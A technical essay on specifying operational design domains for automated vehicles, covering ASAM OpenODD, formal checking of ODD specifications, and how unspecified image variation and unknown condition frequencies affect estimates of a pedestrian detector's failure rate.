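Some conditions are hard to exclude completely. ASAM's example is pedestrians on a freeway, who are rare but do appear after accidents or in traffic jams. An ODD that excluded every freeway where a pedestrian might appear would exclude all freeways. ASAM still requires even fuzzy or uncertain situations to be classed as either inside or outside the ODD, and proposes qualifiers for deciding which.

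For example, under the rule "SUITABLE Freeway EXCEPT WHEN Pedestrians@P8", a freeway is suitable if there are no pedestrians, or if they occur there less than once in 10⁸ hours (about 11,400 years). An outside source, not the vehicle, supplies this rate for a region, a period or both, so that an occasional sighting of a pedestrian doesn't make the vehicle repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD.

A qualifier can add a frequency to the specification, but only as a threshold. A freeway where a pedestrian appears once in 2 × 10⁸ hours and one where none ever appears both pass, and the result does not distinguish them. The bound on pedestrians also does not determine how much of the driving takes place at night or in rain.

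The notation is easy to misread because ASAM first defines "Pedestrians@P8" as true when the rate is low. Under that definition, the statement above would exclude the freeways where pedestrians are rarest. The intended meaning becomes clear only from a logical formula later in the text.

A second qualifier represents the system's confidence in detecting pedestrians. Because ASAM joins the qualifiers with "or", a freeway with frequent pedestrians could pass if detection confidence were above 99%. ASAM advises against putting such engineering values in an ODD, but includes them in several examples.

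### Probability in the concept paper and in OpenODD 1.0.0

ASAM grouped the requirements for its language into 15 clusters, one of which calls for optional qualifiers to represent uncertainty, probability and risk. The intended users wanted more than an optional element. Besides the data scientist who needs to weight test results by exposure, ASAM describes a safety engineer who needs exposure to classify hazards under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In that standard, exposure class E3 covers situations that take up 1% to 10% of operating time. An ODD author might also want to check the specification against public statistics, for instance by adding up the squared differences between probabilities, which is only possible if the specification includes them.

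For a single attribute, ASAM's method is to collect statistics or labelled test drives, sort them into classes and divide each count by the total, which gives a marginal frequency. For a combination such as night, rain, highway and low traffic density, ASAM mentions a value table or probability distribution but marks the method "n/a for now". It adds that exposures to different attributes are not independent in general, so multiplying them can give the wrong frequency for the combination.

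Suppose a vehicle spends 10% of its time in rain and 50% on motorways. Multiplying these shares gives 5% for time on motorways in the rain, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 10%. For a vehicle that obeys the small ODD above, it is 0, because the conditional statement excludes motorways in rain and so makes road type and rain dependent on each other.

Some of the other proposed metrics measure the size of an ODD rather than how often its conditions occur. If the taxonomy allows lane widths from 2 to 4 metres and the ODD includes widths from 2.5 to 4, ASAM calculates that the ODD covers 75% of the range. But the ODD might cover nearly all the roads in one country and fewer than half in another, depending on how wide the lanes are. ASAM therefore allows users to weight these metrics, for example by giving snow a low weight in a country where it is unlikely.

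In its chapter on exposure, ASAM accepts that probabilities would support risk assessment but does not consider them necessary in an ODD specification. A complete specification can therefore lack the probabilities that a safety engineer needs.

The concept became public in early 2022 with the University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* (2022). ASAM began turning it into a standard that August and released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. ASAM's datasheet (2025) describes a data model with taxonomies and modular rules for including or excluding conditions. Users can write an ODD in several formats and convert between them, for example from YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, to a spreadsheet. The standard also models the operational domain, current operational domain and target operational domain.

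ASAM's datasheet for the finished standard does not mention probability or exposure, but it is only a summary, and the full data model may have an optional field for them. Skoglund and colleagues note that a Pkl file could list events with probabilities, but they similarly leave this out of their basic template.

### Formal definitions and automatic checks

Shakeri expresses the yes-or-no test using sets. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and the product of these sets contains every combination of values. With three road types and a yes-or-no attribute for pedestrians, there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. A specification that requires a motorway without pedestrians is true for only one of the six. The ODD is the set of all combinations that make the specification true.

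Shakeri's specifications consist of simple comparisons, such as "road type = motorway", which an author can negate or join with "and". He leaves conditional statements to future work, but this grammar can already express "no motorway in rain" as the negation of "road type = motorway and rainfall > 0". The grammar would need to be extended to limit how long a condition may last.

Formal notation also brings out small differences that are easy to miss in prose. Shakeri's example in words allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed below 60, so a vehicle travelling at exactly 60 km/h is inside only the first ODD.

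Once a specification is in logical form, software can check it. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates ODDs from YAML into SMT-LIB, an input language for solvers, which are programs that look for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The tool then runs a solver called Z3, which returns "SAT" if such values exist and "UNSAT" if they do not. Users can check an ODD on its own for contradictions, or add the current driving conditions to find out whether the vehicle is inside the ODD.

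The worked example is a parking assistant that supports curved parking areas longer than 12 metres, but excludes locations on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane if the surface is snow-covered or has a puddle. The test situation is a curved area 13 metres long, covered in snow and on the shoulder. Z3 returns UNSAT, so the assistant must not operate there. If the user leaves out the exclusions, Z3 returns SAT.

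Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests that compare the tool's translations with the expected output. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against two ODDs, one with six variables and one with 1,000, and found that the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results support the translation's accuracy and speed, but do not show whether an ODD suits the vehicle. The generated code allows any string of text as the surface. If "snow_covered" is misspelled and the tool's grammar does not reject it first, the exclusion will not apply and the solver may accept the situation.

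When the user checks an ODD on its own, SAT means that at least one combination of values satisfies it. An ODD therefore passes even if it requires a combination of weather and road that occurs once in a century.

### Deciding whether to drive

At any moment an automated vehicle is either driving itself or not, so it eventually needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it is inside its ODD. ASAM points out that engineers have neither designed nor tested the system for conditions outside the ODD. In those conditions, the vehicle must refuse to start automated driving or, if it is already driving itself, hand over to a person or make a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder. Khastgir also requires the system to monitor itself and the ODD attributes as it drives, and allows it to switch to a degraded mode when they change significantly. In trials, a safety operator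 may do the monitoring instead.

A probability would not remove the need for this decision, because someone would still have to choose the threshold at which the vehicle stops. How often a condition occurs also matters little once the vehicle is in it. If heavy snow is falling and the system cannot handle snow, the vehicle has to fall back whether snow comes once a decade or every week.

Test engineers need a sharp boundary too. A vehicle's required behaviour outside its ODD is unspecified, so a mistake there does not count as a failed test. If the boundary were vague, a manufacturer could argue after a bad result that the conditions had been outside the ODD.

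Cities can use the same logic to compare their requirements with a vehicle's ODD. In an example from ASAM, a city expects vehicles to cope with cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic. A vehicle whose ODD includes none of these may not drive itself there. The comparison requires no statistics, so the result is the same for a city with one foggy morning a year as for one with fog all winter. If the operator suspended service in fog, though, the second city would lose far more of it.

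A sharp limit in an ODD can still be hard to apply on the road. Someone writing an ODD can assume perfect knowledge of the conditions, while the vehicle has only its sensors, maps and radio links, and little time to compute. Maps can supply some of the information needed, and NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) promotes a map format partly as a way to keep vehicles within their ODDs. Rain and visibility have to be measured, and Shakeri notes that the techniques for measuring current conditions are still largely unstandardised. When rainfall is close to a limit of 10 mm/h, a small measurement error can change whether the vehicle is judged to be inside its ODD. ASAM suggests measuring how often a vehicle wrongly reports that it is inside or outside its ODD, and how long it takes to detect that it has left.

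Even when the test correctly places a vehicle inside its ODD, the perception network may be unable to handle its input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, points out that the ODD boundaries for a whole system do not always match those that matter for a learned component. Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so the list of attributes may omit some conditions that affect the network.

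## Why one attribute description covers so many different images

Suppose an ODD permits A-roads, dry nights and pedestrians. A woman in a dark coat standing at the kerb fits that description, and so does a man in a white shirt running out between parked cars. Their camera images differ greatly, and a perception network may detect one person and miss the other. Several physical steps separate an attribute value from the numbers that reach the network, and every step adds variation that the ODD does not specify.

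### From the road to the pixels

Much of the variation comes from the scene itself. PAS 1883 requires the types of road user to be specified but has no entry for clothing, posture or anything a person carries. It lists buildings and vegetation but not their colours or textures. Abrecht and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same intersection. The description for planning software needs only lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, because their appearance doesn't affect the plan. The description for a camera-based perception component also needs the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view.

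The camera then turns the scene into an image. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into four steps: light arrives, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera's electronics process the signal, and the camera produces the final image. Dust and smoke scatter the arriving light and blur the picture. Droplets or dirt on the lens also change the light before it reaches the sensor. A lamp directly overhead casts strong shadows, and a change from daylight to artificial light alters the colours. An ODD can permit artificial light without specifying the colour or position of the lamps.

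Three settings control how the sensor responds. ISO is its sensitivity to light, shutter speed determines how long it collects light, and aperture is the size of the lens opening. A camera can use any of them to brighten an image of a dark street, but a higher ISO adds noise, a slower shutter blurs a moving cyclist, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. Three images of one street could therefore be equally bright but have different defects. Most cameras choose the settings automatically, and Baek and colleagues point out that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, which may not be best for a network.

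The electronics then reduce noise, adjust the white balance and correct the colours. They cannot restore detail that the sensor never captured. Two camera models can produce different pixel values from the same light because their processing differs.

| Step | Covered by PAS 1883 | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions to scene | Road type, types of road user, weather | Clothing, posture, positions, colours, textures |
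| Scene to light | Light class, position of the sun, cloud | Shadows, reflections, colour of street lamps |
| Light to sensor signal | Nothing | Droplets and dirt on the lens, ISO, shutter speed, aperture |
| Signal to pixels | Nothing | Noise reduction, white balance, camera model |

Camera settings also leave traces in the numbers that a vision network computes from a photograph. Baek and colleagues' *ImageNet-ES* dataset contains about 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images on a screen, taken with different settings. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) used part of this dataset to test a simple classifier that received only the numbers a general-purpose vision network had computed from each photograph. The classifier identified the ISO, shutter speed and aperture well above chance. This is probably because the dataset's settings vary so widely, with ISO values from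 200 to 12,800, so the traces from an ordinary car camera may be fainter.

### Rain, snow and visibility at the vehicle

Even the attributes an ODD includes describe conditions at the sensor only loosely. Khastgir warns that many environmental conditions vary greatly over time and distance, so ordinary weather reports need some interpretation before they apply to an automated vehicle.

Rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the vehicle may far exceed the average in the ODD. The effect on the sensors may also depend on drop size. At 5 mm/h, about 950 drops of 1 mm diameter land on each square centimetre of level ground in an hour. Drops of 2 mm diameter each hold eight times as much water, so only about 120 land. Both showers have the same value in the ODD, but they would leave different patterns on a lens. Khastgir suggests that an ODD may also state the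 type of rain, such as showers or rain over hills, as a rough guide to drop size and to how suddenly the rain begins.

PAS 1883 grades snow by "human-inferred visibility", the distance a person judges they can see when snow alone limits the view. This doesn't measure how the snow affects the vehicle. Khastgir notes that how fast snow builds up on surfaces may matter more than how fast it falls. If snow sticks to a camera's cover, the camera may record almost nothing, but the ODD would still class the snow as light if a person beside the car could see for more than a kilometre.

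Visibility in fog, smoke or dust relates to human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as the eye. Most automotive lidars use infrared light, and the effect of fog, smoke or dust on them depends on the wavelength and on the size and composition of the particles.

Khastgir also offers a physical measure, the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. In uniform fog with a range of V metres, the share of light remaining after d metres is 0.05^(d/V). For a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, that share is 74% if the range is 500 metres but only 22% if it is 100 metres. An ODD that permits fog without specifying a range covers both cases.

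### Two distributions and one equation

The ODD distribution and the sensor data distribution of Abrecht and colleagues fit into one equation. They write W for the set of properties of the world that the ODD distribution covers. The sensor data distribution is conditional on W, so it gives the probability of each sensor reading (and its correct label) once those properties are known. Leaving out the labels, the two combine by an elementary rule of probability:

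p(x) = Σ p(w) p(x | w)

Here x is an image and w is one combination of properties, such as "A-road, dry, night". The sum runs over all combinations.

- p(w) is how often the vehicle meets the combination w. It depends on where and when the vehicle drives.
- p(x | w) is how likely the image x is when w holds. It depends on the camera and on everything about the scene that w leaves out.
- p(x) is the input distribution, the overall probability that x reaches the network.

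The equation works the same way for a group of images. In the shuttle's two towns, it rains during 3% and 30% of service hours. Suppose the towns differ only in p(w), and in both of them water or dirt on the lens blurs 20% of images in rain and 2% in dry weather. The share of blurred images is then 0.03 × 0.20 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 2.5%, in the first town and 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 7.4%, in the second.

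Now suppose the operator fits a lens wiper that reduces the blurred share in rain to 5%. The totals fall to about 2.1% and 2.9%. The weather hasn't changed, so p(w) is the same, but p(x | w) is different. The ODD is the same in all four cases. It determines which combinations w may appear in the sum, but it doesn't specify p(w) or p(x | w).

Some aviation engineers expect an ODD to include more than the J3016 definition requires. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses the term for a description of a learned model's input space, and treats careful characterisation of the input probabilities as a key requirement when defining it. An ODD in that sense would include information about p(x).

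It is tempting to treat p(x | w) as a property of the camera that engineers could measure once and use everywhere. This would work only if w included everything relevant about the scene. Let u stand for the properties that the list omits, such as coat colour or the texture of the road. Then:

p(x | w) = Σ p(u | w) p(x | w, u)

The factor p(u | w) also describes how often things occur in the world, and it can differ from place to place. On dry winter nights, pedestrians in a ski resort may mostly wear bright jackets, while those in a business district wear dark coats. A manufacturer that measured p(x | w) in the resort would have the wrong distribution for the business district, even with the same camera and the correct p(w).

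Both factors can also change over time. Abrecht and colleagues give seasons, fashion, new technology and the ageing of sensors as examples. They treat differences in how developers capture and process data as a separate problem, which they call domain mismatch. Test images may come from a different camera or a simulator, or developers may have normalised them differently. Such a test set has a different p(x | w), so its error rate may not match the one on the road. Abrecht and colleagues add that a planned mixture of cameras can still be useful, either to vary the training data or to test robustness.

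### Why nobody can finish the specification

Abrecht and colleagues claim that the possible combinations at the level of pixels are practically infinite, so "detailed specification becomes impossible". They also claim that nobody can, in practice, determine the set of all relevant properties W.

There are 256^3,000,000, or about 10^7,200,000, possible one-megapixel colour images at 8 bits per channel, but the seven attributes counted earlier give only a few hundred thousand cells. If the images were divided equally among these cells, the number in each would still have about 7.2 million digits, only five or six fewer than the total.

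Since nearly all of these images are noise, it is fairer to count only things people would recognise. If one pedestrian on a dry A-road at night can have 10 colours of upper clothing, 10 colours of lower clothing, 8 facing directions, 4 postures, 20 distances and 50 positions across the picture, there are 3.2 million combinations, all in one attribute cell. With two pedestrians there are about ten trillion. Both counts keep the street, the parked cars and the camera settings fixed.

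The short rule "all images with an average brightness below 40" covers an astronomical number of images, so a large number alone doesn't make specification impossible. But nobody knows a short rule in terms of pixels for "contains a pedestrian", which is the main reason for using a trained network. People can specify the images only indirectly, through properties of the world, so the completeness of W matters.

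W remains incomplete partly because the world changes, as it did when electric scooters appeared, and partly because it is unclear in advance which properties are relevant to a particular network. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network learns its own features during training and that most of these are hard for people to interpret. A property that no engineer would think to list may therefore affect the result. For this reason, they want developers to use the ODD to plan where to collect data and to rely on recordings from varied real situations for the details that nobody specified.

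### Error rates within one description

None of this would matter much if networks handled all the images in a cell equally well. Several experiments show that they don't.

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) tested this with artificial images of minivans, described by five properties: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. The values of these properties combined into 18,720 subgroups. The researchers chose 1,230 of them so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once. An image generator produced 16 pictures from a written description of each subgroup, and five image classifiers classified the vehicle in each picture.

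The classifiers almost always recognised a minivan in front of a neutral background. One of the worst subgroups was the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, where one classifier, ViT-B/16, labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. When the researchers changed only one property at a time, it still recognised the minivan. They suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed near snowy forests, and that a view from behind hides the plough. PAS 1883 has entries for snow, vegetation and types of vehicle, but not for a vehicle's colour or the side facing the camera.

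The image generator could have caused some of these errors by drawing vehicles that were not clearly minivans. But most of the images probably did show minivans, because another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, mistook only 1% of the images in this subgroup for snowplows, while an older one, VGG16, mistook 25%. The classifiers also mistook between 6 and 8 of 16 real photographs that matched the description for snowplows. ConvNeXt-B mistook 6, despite its good result on the generated images. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that the error isn't limited to generated images.

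These were general image classifiers, not detectors for driving. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. An ODD would describe all of these people simply as "pedestrians". The study used software to derive each person's posture from the marked positions of 17 points on the body, and compared how often the detectors missed different groups of pedestrians. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed about 22% of pedestrians on average.

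| Comparison | Difference in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Legs together rather than apart or bent | 6.8 higher |
| Elbows straight rather than bent | 4.9 higher |
| Seen from the side rather than from the front | 3.0 higher |
| Seen from the side rather than from behind | 6.3 higher |
| A joint of the lower body hidden rather than visible | 21.1 higher |
| A joint of the upper body hidden rather than visible | 12.2 higher |
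| A point on the head hidden rather than visible | 4.7 higher |

The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road and so include some of the pedestrians who matter most. Leaving out people less than 110 pixels tall didn't change the direction of the differences. But the comparison doesn't hold weather or lighting constant, so these might explain some of the gaps.

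The gaps also depend on the detector. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by about 33 points for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, but by only about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN, which was trained to detect pedestrians. A list of the properties that matter for one detector may therefore work poorly for another.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for weak groups of pedestrians. A second network labelled each pedestrian's clothing colour, skin colour, age and gender, and a search algorithm found the combinations with the most errors. On BDD100k, a driving dataset with many night scenes, one group containing 14% of the pedestrians had an error rate of about 22%, against an average of about 6%. On Cityscapes, a dataset with many grey-toned street scenes,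 a group containing 9% had an error rate of about 10%, against 1.5%. Clothing colour, skin colour and how much of the person was hidden repeatedly appeared in the descriptions of weak groups on both datasets. The error rates are estimates that correct for mistakes in the automatic labels. The method also finds correlations rather than causes, so dark clothing might appear in a weak group partly because many of the images are dark.

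A track test can separate the effect of clothing from that of lighting. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night, varying its clothing and the street lighting. With low beams and no street lighting, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 30% when the mannequin wore black. When reflective strips were added to make the mannequin more conspicuous, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed down at all. Across all trials, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84%, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

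These cars have driver assistance rather than an ADS, and the results depend on braking decisions as well as perception. Still, the road, approach speed and type of road user were the same throughout, and an ODD based on PAS 1883 would not distinguish between the outfits at a given level of lighting. With high beams, the Mazda slowed by 68% for the mannequin in black, more than twice as much as with low beams.

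The camera can have a large effect even when the scene doesn't change. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 printed pictures in a dark room under five levels of light. For each picture and light level, they used automatic exposure and 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They repeated the process with two print sizes and different zoom settings, and tested 12 versions of image classifiers on the photographs.

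| Print and zoom | Average over manual exposures | Automatic exposure | Best exposure for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 31% | 54% | 79% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 37% | 61% | 81% |
| Large print, wide view | 56% | 86% | 95% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 59% | 88% | 96% |

The percentages are average accuracies. With the small print and the wide view, they range from 31% to 79% for the same pictures under the same lights, depending only on the exposure. The low figure includes settings that a well-designed camera would not use, and the high one comes from picking the best exposure after seeing the results. The column for automatic exposure is closer to normal use, and accuracy there ranges from 54% to 88%, depending on print size and zoom. Twenty printed pictures are a small sample and are not traffic scenes, so the percentages don't transfer to a vehicle. But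 the experiment isolates the camera's contribution, which none of the pedestrian studies could do.

### Whether finer attributes would close the gap

One could object that these experiments show only that the attribute lists are too coarse. If clothing, posture and lens condition affect the error rate, developers could add them, and Khastgir allows authors to extend the taxonomy. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) gives an example of a finer list for pedestrian perception, which includes low light, glare, motion blur, dense crowds, small or distant pedestrians, and pedestrians who may be partly hidden by vehicles. Prototype software recognises these conditions from measurements such as average brightness, image sharpness and the height of the box around a person. These measurements are closer to what the network receives than a weather report is.

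Finer attributes help. Once developers know that a detector misses people in dark clothing, for example, they can collect more images of such people and retrain it. But this does not show that adding attributes could ever complete the list.

One obstacle is the number of combinations. Two leg positions, two elbow positions, three viewing directions and 17 body points that are each either visible or hidden combine in 12 × 2^17, or about 1.6 million, ways. The dataset used by Khoshkdahan and colleagues has fewer than 200,000 pedestrians, so at least seven in eight combinations would be empty, even without including weather. Developers can group the body points into three regions, which leaves only 96 combinations. They can also test selected combinations, as Metzen and colleagues did with 7% of their subgroups, but this guarantees coverage only for combinations of up to three properties, so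 it could miss an error that requires four at once.

Inaccurate labels are another obstacle. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate that their labelling network recognised only 30% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in BDD100k and 23% in Cityscapes. Hüger's measurements avoid some of this difficulty but can introduce others. The prototype identifies dense crowds by counting the people detected, so if a detector misses half of a crowd, the image may not count as crowded.

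Engineers also cannot know that a list is complete. Few would have thought to list "orange vehicle seen from behind near a snowy forest" before a test revealed a problem with such images. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that any method based on an ODD's concepts suffers if those concepts are incomplete. Metzen and colleagues note that some groups of images, such as those with a common geometric layout, are difficult to describe in words.

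The case for finer attributes is stronger if the goal is only to estimate a failure rate. The network's error rate within each cell then has to be the same on the road as in the test data, but the images in a cell don't have to look alike. An omitted property makes the two rates differ only if it affects the error rate and is more or less common on the road than in the tests. Coat colour matters if the network misses dark coats and the new town has more of them. The colour of the letterboxes probably doesn't matter. Developers can look for missing properties by comparing error rates for the same cell in two cities. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the list of attributes lacks something relevant. Similar rates don't rule out a difference in a third city.

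Adding attributes makes the cells finer, so the images within each cell become more alike and p(x | w) is less likely to change between places. But p(w) must then be estimated for many more cells from the same hours of recorded driving, and most of those cells will contain few recordings or none.

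## What unknown frequencies do to an estimated failure rate

A network's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Someone who knows the failure rate in every condition but not how often each occurs can give only a range for the overall rate, and that range may be too wide to use.

### The weighted average

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines the failure probability of a learned model as the sum of the probabilities of occurring of all the inputs the model gets wrong. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so the randomness comes entirely from which inputs arrive.

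Nobody can work through this sum image by image, but engineers can group the images by attribute cell. Let p(a) be the share of inputs that belong to cell a, and r(a) the share of those inputs on which the model fails. The overall failure rate R is then:

R = Σ p(a) r(a)

The sum runs over all cells and is exact if every input belongs to exactly one cell. The rate r(a) is an average over all the images in a cell, so it depends on the factor p(x | w) from the previous section.

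*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the effect of the weights with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have reached the German figure by reweighting the results.

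The next example uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a pedestrian detector in two towns, A and B. Both towns are inside the same ODD, which permits rain and darkness. For any given cell, the detector has the same failure rate in both towns.

| Cell | Misses per 1,000 encounters | Share of encounters, town A | Share, town B | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% |
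| Dry night | 4 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Rainy day | 3 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Rainy night | 20 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Overall misses per 1,000 | | 2.75 | 5.95 | 7.0 |

For town A, the calculation is 0.65 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.75. The detector misses more than twice as many pedestrians per encounter in town B as in town A. Rainy nights account for 36% of the misses in town A and 67% in town B.

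The last column shows the failure rate a team would estimate by testing every cell equally often. The estimate of 7.0 is above the true rate in both towns, but equal weighting is not always this cautious, because the result depends on how finely the taxonomy divides each condition. Suppose the team splits dry days by the five cloud levels in PAS 1883, and cloud makes no difference to the detector. There are now eight cells, five of them with a rate of 1, and the equally weighted average drops to 4.0. That is below the true rate in town B, although neither the detector nor the town has changed.

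The weights also have to match the unit of the failure rate. These rates are per encounter with a pedestrian, so p(a) is a share of encounters, while weather records give shares of hours. If rainy nights account for 10% of driving hours in town A, but the vehicle meets half as many pedestrians per hour on those nights as it does on average, rainy nights account for 5% of encounters. Using the 10% figure would double their contribution to the estimated failure rate.

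### How much partial knowledge narrows the range

If a developer knows the four failure rates and the ODD but nothing about how often each cell occurs, R could be anything from 1 to 20. The ODD allows a vehicle to meet pedestrians only on dry days, which would give a rate of 1, or only on rainy nights, which would give a rate of 20.

Now suppose the developer learns that 15% of encounters in town A happen in rain. The failure rate is lowest if every encounter happens by day, which gives 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.30. It is highest if every encounter happens at night, which gives 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 20 = 6.40.

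Next, the developer learns that 25% of encounters happen at night. Both marginal frequencies are now known, but not how often rain and night coincide. Let q be the share of encounters on rainy nights. The other shares follow from it: 0.15 − q for rainy days, 0.25 − q for dry nights and 0.60 + q for dry days. Putting these into the formula gives:

R = 2.05 + 14q

The share q must be between 0 and 0.15, the total share of rain, so R is between 2.05 and 4.15. Calculating R exactly requires the joint frequency, q = 0.05.

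| What the developer knows about town A | Misses per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| The ODD permits all four cells | 1 to 20 |
| Rain in 15% of encounters | 1.30 to 6.40 |
| Rain in 15%, night in 25% | 2.05 to 4.15 |
| The share of every cell | 2.75 |

Knowing two marginal frequencies, which are fairly easy to find, narrows the original range by almost nine tenths. This is enough to show that the detector passes in town A if it may miss at most 5 pedestrians per 1,000, but not enough to determine whether it passes if the limit is 3.

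A developer who assumed that rain and night were independent would multiply 0.15 by 0.25, get q = 0.0375, and estimate R at about 2.6. This estimate is close to the true value because rain is only slightly more common at night in town A. In a place where nearly all the rain fell in the evening, the same assumption would make the estimate much too optimistic.

The marginals are less useful for town B. With rain in 40% of encounters and night in 45%, R is between 3.15 and 8.75. This range overlaps with town A's, so the marginals alone don't determine which town has the higher failure rate.

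The 14 in the equation is the increase in the miss rate when rain and darkness combine, beyond their separate effects. Night adds 3 misses to the dry-day rate and rain adds 2, so if the effects only added up, the rate on a rainy night would be 6 instead of 20. The factor in front of q would then be zero, and the marginals would determine the overall rate exactly. Engineers could therefore reduce their uncertainty by improving the detector on rainy nights, without collecting any weather data. If the rainy-night rate fell to 6, the range from the ODD alone would shrink to between 1 and 6, and the towns would have rates of 2.05 and 3.15.

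If every cell had the same failure rate, the frequencies would not affect the overall estimate. The pedestrian studies described earlier give little reason to expect equal rates.

All of these ranges treat the rates within the cells as known, but they are estimates too. If the figure of 20 came from 4 misses in 200 encounters on rainy nights, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 50 per 1,000. Even if the frequencies and the other rates were known exactly, this uncertainty would leave town A's rate anywhere from 2.0 to 4.25, and town B's from about 3 to 12. Town B's range is four times as wide because rainy nights are four times as common there.

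### Droplets on the lens

Even someone who knows every attribute frequency can get the wrong failure rate. Suppose the detector's rate of 20 on rainy nights is an average over two situations. In a quarter of those encounters, there are droplets on the lens and the detector misses 50 pedestrians per 1,000. In the rest, the lens is clear and the detector misses 10 per 1,000. The average is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20.

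If the wipers wear out and the share of encounters with droplets rises to half, the rate on rainy nights becomes 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30, and town A's overall rate rises from 2.75 to 3.25. It still rains as often and at the same times of day, so recalculating town A's R from current attribute frequencies and the old test results would give 2.75 again. In town B, the same wear would raise the rate from 5.95 to 7.95.

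Adding droplets to the list of attributes would split the rainy-night cell in two and make the formula exact again. The only protection against properties that nobody has listed is to keep counting failures in service and comparing them with the prediction.

Splitting encounters by attribute makes that comparison quicker. In town A as a whole, a rise from 2.75 to 3.25 would exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance, after about 44,000 encounters. On rainy nights alone, where the rate rises from 20 to 30, about 800 encounters would be enough, and the operator would find these among about 16,000 encounters of all kinds. The operator would still need a way to find out which pedestrians the detector had missed.

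### Tests without a failure

The detector in the example fails often enough for its failures to be counted. Developers of safety-critical systems, by contrast, often run a long test and see no failures. They can then put an upper limit on the failure rate, but they cannot conclude that it is zero.

If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving for p gives an exact limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* shows for medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

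In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is one in 1,000.

The rarer the event, the more hours of driving are needed. The European Commission's indicative figure for fully automated vehicles is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. To support it with the same rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. That would take about 3,400 years for one vehicle driving continuously, or a little over eight years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles each driving ten hours a day.

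The rule depends on assumptions that *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) sets out for autonomous vehicles. The paper divides operation into "demands", such as single trips, and assumes that mishaps on different demands are independent and equally likely. These assumptions can hold even for a vehicle that meets both dry days and rainy nights. If each encounter is a random draw from everything that happens in town A, the chance of a miss before the weather is known is 2.75 in 1,000 for every encounter.

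A team that samples at random from real operation doesn't need a list of attributes or estimates of p(a), because the sample already contains each condition in roughly the right proportion. Musa and Ackerman took this approach.

However, the limit applies only to the distribution the team sampled. Suppose a team tests the invented detector in 1,000 encounters, all on dry days. The true miss rate on dry days is 1 per 1,000, so the team has a 37% chance of seeing no misses. If that happens, it can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 per 1,000. This is correct for dry days and, by luck, just about true in town A, but in town B the detector misses nearly twice as many. More dry-day tests would lower the limit and put the claim about town B further from the truth.

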